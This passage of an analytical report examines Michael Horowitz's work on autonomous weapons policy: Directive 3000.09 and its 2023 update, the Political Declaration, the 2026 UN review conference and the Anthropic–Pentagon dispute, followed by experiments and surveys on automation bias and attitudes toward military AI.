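4. **Review before fielding.** The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research. The officials now need evidence from realistic tests, including tests of what an enemy might do to fool the munition. They also check the training of operators, the final legal review and whether engineers can reprogram the system quickly.
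5. **Later changes.** If the Army adds air-defence vehicles to the library and the change goes substantially beyond the original approval, the munition must pass both reviews again.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the two senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver does not cover the general requirements for human judgement and testing, which appear elsewhere in the directive.

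It is unclear how often anyone has used this process. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch reports that when campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. Congress has since required an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029.

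### The 2023 update and its authorship

Paul Scharre led the Pentagon working group that drafted the original directive in 2012, so Horowitz did not write it. Sources differ on Horowitz's part in the 2023 version. Schneider, introducing him, said both that he "wrote" the directive and that he oversaw the office that rewrote it. CSIS described him as the official responsible for "shepherding" the policy, and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapons policymaker departs for academia* credits him with "a major role". The best-supported description is that his Emerging Capabilities Policy Office managed the update. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, approved it. Horowitz explained the new version to reporters on the day of its release. He told them, for example, that the department saw no need to add cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development,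 fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Under the directive, requests for senior review go to the director of his former office.

The Pentagon's announcement, reprinted as ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), said that the core of the policy had not changed. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, broadly agrees, but his notes on the text show changes in both directions. The update tightened the policy by:

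- adding a geographic limit to the existing limit on time, so that no weapon may roam indefinitely;
- requiring a new review when a weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially;
- making staff record, during the purchasing process, why a weapon does not need review;
- tying the directive to the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI.

It also loosened the policy. Under the earlier text, testing had to "ensure" that weapons work as intended, while the new one requires "sufficient confidence". A supervised defensive weapon no longer has to be near the people it protects, and the department can put one on an uncrewed ship without special approval. Scharre notes that the exemption for uncrewed ships, unlike the one for crewed ships and bases, is not limited to sudden or massed attacks.

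The January 2023 text still appears to be in force. The defense secretary must notify the defense committees in Congress within 30 days of any change, and no change had become public by early December 2026. The current policy covers combatant commands, so it would apply to the Autonomous Warfare Command, whose deadlines Vincent reported that month.

Other pressures on the directive are growing. Its requirements are departmental policy, not statute, so the board the Pentagon created in January 2026 to waive non-statutory rules might be able to set aside some of the directive's testing requirements. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said the military is developing procedures for different levels of autonomy according to risk. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, called for an update to the definitions because people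 still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

### Confidence-building measures and the Political Declaration

While the directive deals with American weapons, Horowitz's work on confidence-building measures examines how rivals might misread one another's. Julia Ciocca and Lauren Kahn described the problem in an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. After a military accident, governments often blame human error and move on, but according to Perry World House's summary of the article, this may not work as well once machines make more of the decisions.

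In their 2020 *Orbis* article, Horowitz, Kahn and Casey Mahoney made the general case for using confidence-building measures to reduce such risks. Horowitz and Scharre proposed specific measures in their 2021 paper for CNAS. The United States launched the Political Declaration two years later and published a revised text in November 2023. It adopted some of their ideas and left out others:

| Proposal by Horowitz and Scharre | Political Declaration, November 2023 text |
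|---|---|
| Talks between militaries and between academics | Endorsing states agree to continue discussions among themselves |
| More openness about testing, and shared standards for it | States should test systems throughout their life, but need not share methods |
| An agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, like the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea | Not included |
| Marking autonomous systems so that others can recognise them | Not included |
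| Areas closed to autonomous systems | Not included |
| Strict human control over nuclear launches | In the February 2023 text, but not in the revised one |
| No uncrewed platforms for launching nuclear weapons | Not included |

The Declaration mostly contains steps that a government can take alone, such as legal reviews, training and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Several closely match the Pentagon's own ethical principles, including the demand for "explicit, well-defined uses". Most of the measures it leaves out would need agreement with a rival, and it has no system of inspection. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but not China or Russia. It therefore spreads American practice among willing states but does little about a crisis between the United States and its main rivals, which was the original reason for confidence-building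 measures.

Apart from Horowitz, Bonnie Jenkins is the Declaration's clearest link to Perry World House. She presented it in The Hague. Kahn's biography does not mention the Declaration.

### The UN review conference

Supporters of binding rules have pursued them through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. Before the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on autonomous weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting them.

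The conference ended on 21 November without a commitment to binding rules. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They chose "elaborate" because Russia refused to accept "negotiate", as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, and the resulting "instrument" has no settled legal status. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

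The result supports Horowitz's emphasis on modest, voluntary steps, since the military powers that matter most would not accept more. It also supports the campaigners' complaint that those powers are using the talks to gain time.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The same questions arose in a contract dispute in early 2026. The Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four companies in July 2025, including Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might become critical to national defence, but said that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power them.

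Michael gave the Pentagon's side in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He said that when he asked about a Chinese hypersonic missile that left 90 seconds to respond, and then about a drone swarm, Anthropic offered an exception each time. He rejected this approach because he could not predict every use over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account.

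Michael also argued that nobody could object to a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. A supervised laser of this kind would not need senior review under Directive 3000.09. His examples are therefore among the least controversial uses of autonomy, and they do not address Anthropic's concern about whether a language model should control less predictable attacks.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court on 9 March and won a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 8 April, a federal appeals court denied the company's request for a stay. The Congressional Research Service says this denial undid the injunction, and its account, updated on 21 April, records no final ruling.

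Horowitz told Schneider that the confrontation was "needless". He agreed with Anthropic that large language models were not ready for autonomous weapons, and said the Pentagon was not trying to use them that way. The judgement that they were not ready concerns the models of early 2026 and might not hold for better ones.

He criticised Anthropic for writing about "fully autonomous weapons", a phrase he said nobody could define. That claim is a little too strong, because the Congressional Research Service uses "full autonomy" for weapons that operate with no human in the loop or supervising. But the wording affects what a ban would cover. A ban on fully autonomous weapons in that sense would not cover a ship's gun with an off switch, even though the gun is autonomous under the directive.

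Horowitz was more sympathetic to a proposed distinction between AI that runs in the cloud and AI that runs on the weapon itself. A cloud-only model could not power most autonomous weapons, because a weapon that has lost its data link cannot connect to it. Such a model could still help plan a campaign or recommend targets to a general, and Horowitz considers excessive trust in that kind of advice the greater danger.

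## Experiments and surveys on trust in AI

People may trust a machine's advice too much because they do not understand the machine. In *The AI Literacy Gap Hobbling American Officialdom* (2020), Horowitz and Kahn argued that the people who decide how the US government uses AI know too little to use it well. Hiring more engineers would not solve this, because generals, congressional staff and senior officials make the decisions, and few of them have technical training. Without a basic knowledge of AI, they do not know what to ask about a system. They may also overestimate how well they understand it and approve uses that lead to avoidable accidents. Congress had recently required the Pentagon to plan AI education for service members, but Horowitz and Kahn noted that most policymakers are civilians. Their recommendations included wargames, introductory coding lessons, training on cognitive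 bias and an AI specialist on every senior leader's staff.

Skills are still a constraint. Researchers at Brookings, a think tank, found that federal agencies' use of AI grew quickly between 2023 and 2025, but limited staff capacity slowed the growth. A House draft of the defence bill for fiscal 2027 would require the Pentagon's civilian acquisition staff to stay proficient in AI, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.

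In his 2026 interview with Schneider, Horowitz said that troops in the field have procedures, training and incentives that discourage careless reliance on AI, but that these do not necessarily apply to senior leaders. His example was the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system named after Project Maven. It combines open and classified information in a dashboard for commanders and may give them increasingly specific recommendations.

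Commanders have good reasons to want software like Maven. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that twenty people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to perform about as well as an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. These figures measure speed and staffing, not how often a commander should have overruled the software.

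### An experiment in nine countries

A commander can trust an automated system too much or too little. Automation bias means relying on a system more than its reliability warrants. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita examined this bias in incidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, airliners, and Army and Navy air defences, and warned that it can cause even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice despite evidence that it deserves trust. Kahn and colleagues gave the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

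In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to such advice. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were nationally representative except in China and Russia, where they covered only urban adults. The experiment worked as follows:

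1. Participants learned to tell their own military's aircraft from an enemy's by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised five times with no time limit and found out each time whether they were right.
2. They then classified ten more aircraft. In the first five rounds they had ten seconds and could see the features only partly. In the last five they had seven seconds and could not see one of the features at all.
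3. In most rounds, a "team member" then gave advice. This was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and the description said that it had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. Chance determined the type of adviser, its description and whether the advice was right.
4. Participants could keep their answer or change it. In a control condition, they received no advice and could not change anything.

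Suppose the picture shows an enemy aircraft and the algorithm disagrees with the participant. There are four possible outcomes:

| First answer | Algorithm's advice | Participant switches | Participant refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Enemy" (right) | "Friendly" (wrong) | Automation bias | Correct rejection |
| "Friendly" (wrong) | "Enemy" (right) | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |

This classification comes from the 2026 follow-up. The 2023 paper's main results count every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they measure how much people relied on advice rather than how often it misled them.

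Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to switch most, because of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. To test this, they combined each person's familiarity with AI, experience of using it and score on a short quiz into an index of "AI background". The predicted chance of switching on an algorithm's advice was 20 per cent at the bottom of this index, rose to a peak of 25 per cent and fell to 16 per cent at the top. For familiarity alone, it rose more steeply at first, from 19 to 29 per cent, before falling to 22.

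Participants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to follow an algorithm's advice and switch in the harder rounds, about twice the effect of describing the algorithm as well tested. People who had failed every practice round switched more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. Participants followed a well-tested human more often than a well-tested algorithm, but they preferred the algorithm when the adviser was still in testing.

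The curve supports the case for AI literacy, but if a little knowledge makes people rely on AI more, some remedies, such as a short coding course, could make sceptical officials overconfident. The experiment compared people who already differed in their experience of AI, rather than teaching them about it, and they may have differed in other ways too.

The evidence is also weaker for the fall at the top of the curve than for the rise. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, so the index mostly reflects self-reported familiarity and experience. About three-quarters of participants scored below 0.31, while the highest scores were near 0.9, so there is little data on what happens at the top. Low switching there could reflect aversion to AI rather than good judgement. The best evidence for good judgement comes from participants who did badly in the practice rounds.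 Among their switches that changed whether an answer was right, the share that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased.

It is also hard to say how much participants should have trusted the algorithm. The design appears to have made right and wrong advice equally likely, even from an adviser with "extensive testing". With only two possible answers, such advice was no better than guessing, but participants had no way to know this. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what makes people follow advice than of whether they follow it too much.

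### The West Point comparison

Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course on international relations, and 236 took part for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

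| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the algorithm's wrong advice, as a share of all easier rounds with an algorithm | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Predicted chance of following the algorithm when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as refusing the algorithm's right advice, as a share of all easier rounds with an algorithm | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was well tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
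| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Accuracy in practice | 52% | 77% |

The predicted figures are higher than those in the first row because they cover only the rounds in which the algorithm was wrong. They also adjust for age, sex, practice score, AI background and trust in AI. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

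Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are better at matching their trust to a system's quality. A simpler explanation is that cadets are reluctant to change their minds. Overall, they switched a little over half as often as the public, and they were about as reluctant to switch after advice from a human as after advice from an algorithm. Separating good judgement from stubbornness would require knowing how often participants who were wrong accepted a correction.

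The figures for algorithm aversion are probably not good evidence of judgement. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of hearing from an algorithm, the expected number of rounds with an algorithm's advice is 1,560. The analysis includes 1,592, which suggests that some are rounds in which the algorithm agreed with a participant's correct answer, where keeping the answer is not aversion. The apparent finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias is therefore unreliable. The cadets' response to testing is better evidence of judgement, since they switched almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser, while the public made almost no distinction.

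The cadets also knew more about AI. Their average background score was 0.41, against 0.25 for the public, and they were more sceptical that AI is more accurate than people. But in the adjusted analysis, being a cadet predicted who followed wrong advice, and AI background did not. This weakens the case that AI literacy explains the difference, although the analysis tested for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier study.

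The comparison also cannot show that West Point's training caused the difference. The cadets had chosen a military career and the academy had selected them, so they were not assigned to it at random. Men made up 72 per cent of the cadet sample, compared with 43 per cent of the public group. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widely used. Kahn and colleagues accept that this probably explains some of the cadets' familiarity with AI, but argue that the surveys are still comparable because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology.

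The experiment's conditions were even less like those senior commanders face. The cadets had never run a war, and the only pressure they faced was a time limit. The analysis of errors used rounds in which participants could check the algorithm's answer by looking at the aircraft. A commander using Maven may have no comparable way to check a recommendation that combines many sources. The experiment also didn't test whether people fail to act when a system gives no warning.

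The results make the Political Declaration's call for training against automation bias seem worth pursuing, but they do not show what the training should include. Kahn and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with mid- and late-career officers, which would come much closer to testing Horowitz's worry about senior leaders.

### How experts react to AI in a crisis

Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, studied a more experienced group in *Algorithms and Influence* (2022). Lin-Greenberg presented what appears to be the same research at the Cato Institute, a think tank. It used survey experiments with American national security practitioners, whose decisions in an imagined crisis changed significantly when either their own side or the rival used AI. This matters for theories of escalation, which often depend on how leaders perceive a rival's actions. But a significant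 change could be toward either restraint or force.

In two newer simulations, Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University compared military and policy professionals who had no AI, AI as a decision aid or AI with the authority to act. Participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence when AI was in charge, according to the VCU Wilder School. Those with AI as a tactical aid behaved much as people do in a traditional crisis. The school also reports that in another of Whyte's simulations, emergency managers and security professionals doubted themselves more when an attack was entirely AI-driven than when human hackers were behind it.

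Professionals seem to be warier of a machine that takes control than of one that only advises them. This fits Horowitz's view that advice is the more serious danger. But behaving normally with an AI aid is automation bias only if the aid is less reliable than its users assume.

### What officials and the public support

Attitude surveys cannot show whether people trust AI too much, but they do show which uses they will accept. In October 2020, Horowitz and Kahn (2021), in *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, surveyed 690 local officials in the United States, who help decide how police forces and public services use AI. The researchers calculated net support by subtracting the percentage of officials against each use from the percentage in favour:

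- planning for natural disasters: +45
- surveillance of military targets: +38
- surveillance of criminal suspects: +20
- responding to emergency calls: +18
- use of military force: −12
- hiring and promoting local officials: −25
- general monitoring of the population: −27
- decisions about prison sentences: −32

The 50-point gap in support between using AI to watch a military target and using it in the use of force suggests that the officials' attitudes to military AI depended on the task. They were also less keen on AI when it affected them personally. With self-driving cars, 39 per cent were more supportive of the technology than willing to ride in it, and only 10 per cent were more willing than supportive. Officials who already used AI tended to be more supportive of it in several areas, including disaster planning and military surveillance, but not in the use of force.

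The American public has similar reservations about weapons. Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023), in *Adopting AI*, compared surveys of 1,000 adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020. Average support, on a scale from 1 (very unsupportive) to 4 (very supportive), was:

| Autonomous technology | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 2.35 | 2.41 |
| Surgery | 2.48 | 2.37 |
| Cyber defence | 2.57 | 2.36 |
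| Weapons | 2.20 | 2.03 |

Support for autonomous weapons rose to 2.31 in 2020 when the question specified a mission of high importance to national security, but it was still below the midpoint of 2.5.

People with more AI experience and knowledge were more supportive of every application except weapons. In the 2020 survey, moving from low to high experience and knowledge raised support by 9 per cent for vehicles, 10 per cent for surgery and 6 per cent for cyber defence. Using AI accounted for most of this effect. Scores on a knowledge quiz made no significant difference, though the researchers suspected that the quiz was too hard. If they were wrong, using AI makes people more comfortable with it even when they don't understand it, and wider use would not close the gap in AI literacy.

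The researchers also expected people to accept automation more readily if they had already handed the task to someone else. The results for driving supported this. Among people who had never used a ride-hailing app before the pandemic, 42 per cent supported autonomous vehicles, compared with more than 60 per cent of those who had. Contrary to the prediction, support for autonomous surgery was no higher than for autonomous vehicles, even though almost everyone leaves surgery to a doctor. The researchers suggested that passengers can choose to take back control of a car, whereas patients on an operating table cannot take over the surgery.

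### AI researchers and military work

Some people who know AI well also oppose autonomous weapons. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports the joint survey with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In September and October 2019, the team contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 answered at least part of the survey.

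The researchers' views depended heavily on the kind of military work. Fifty-eight per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20 per cent for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6 per cent for logistics. If their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31 per cent said they would resign or threaten to, and 25 per cent said they would speak out publicly. The question was hypothetical, but in 2018 some 3,000 Google employees had signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Of those surveyed, 59 per cent supported Google's decision and 9 per cent opposed it.

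Some of this opposition reflected distrust of the military rather than of the technology. Researchers working in the United States rated their trust in the US military to shape AI in the public interest at an average of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3. The American public rated theirs at 1.56 in a 2018 survey. The researchers trusted the United Nations more, rating it 1.74, compared with the public's 1.06.

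These results describe the field before large language models became commercial products and their makers signed contracts with the Pentagon. Many of today's researchers had not yet entered the field, and the survey may have under-represented those who build products in industry. Still, some of the distinctions have lasted. Anthropic's position in 2026, which allowed much military work but not fully autonomous weapons, was close to the majority view in 2019.

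The same survey asked where researchers might move, which affects the talent available to each country's companies and armed forces. Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues (2021), in *Skilled and Mobile*, found that 58 per cent of those living outside the United States saw at least a one-in-four chance of moving there within three years. Britain came next with 35 per cent, then Canada with 28. China appealed mainly to people who had studied there, 53 per cent of whom thought they might move back.

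Professional opportunities attracted the researchers most, and 91 per cent of them called these important. But 69 per cent of those living in the United States said visa and immigration problems seriously hindered AI research there, compared with 44 per cent in Britain and 29 per cent in Canada. The researchers answered before the pandemic and before the United States suspended new H-1B visas for skilled workers in June 2020, so their plans are a poor predictor of where AI researchers will go now.
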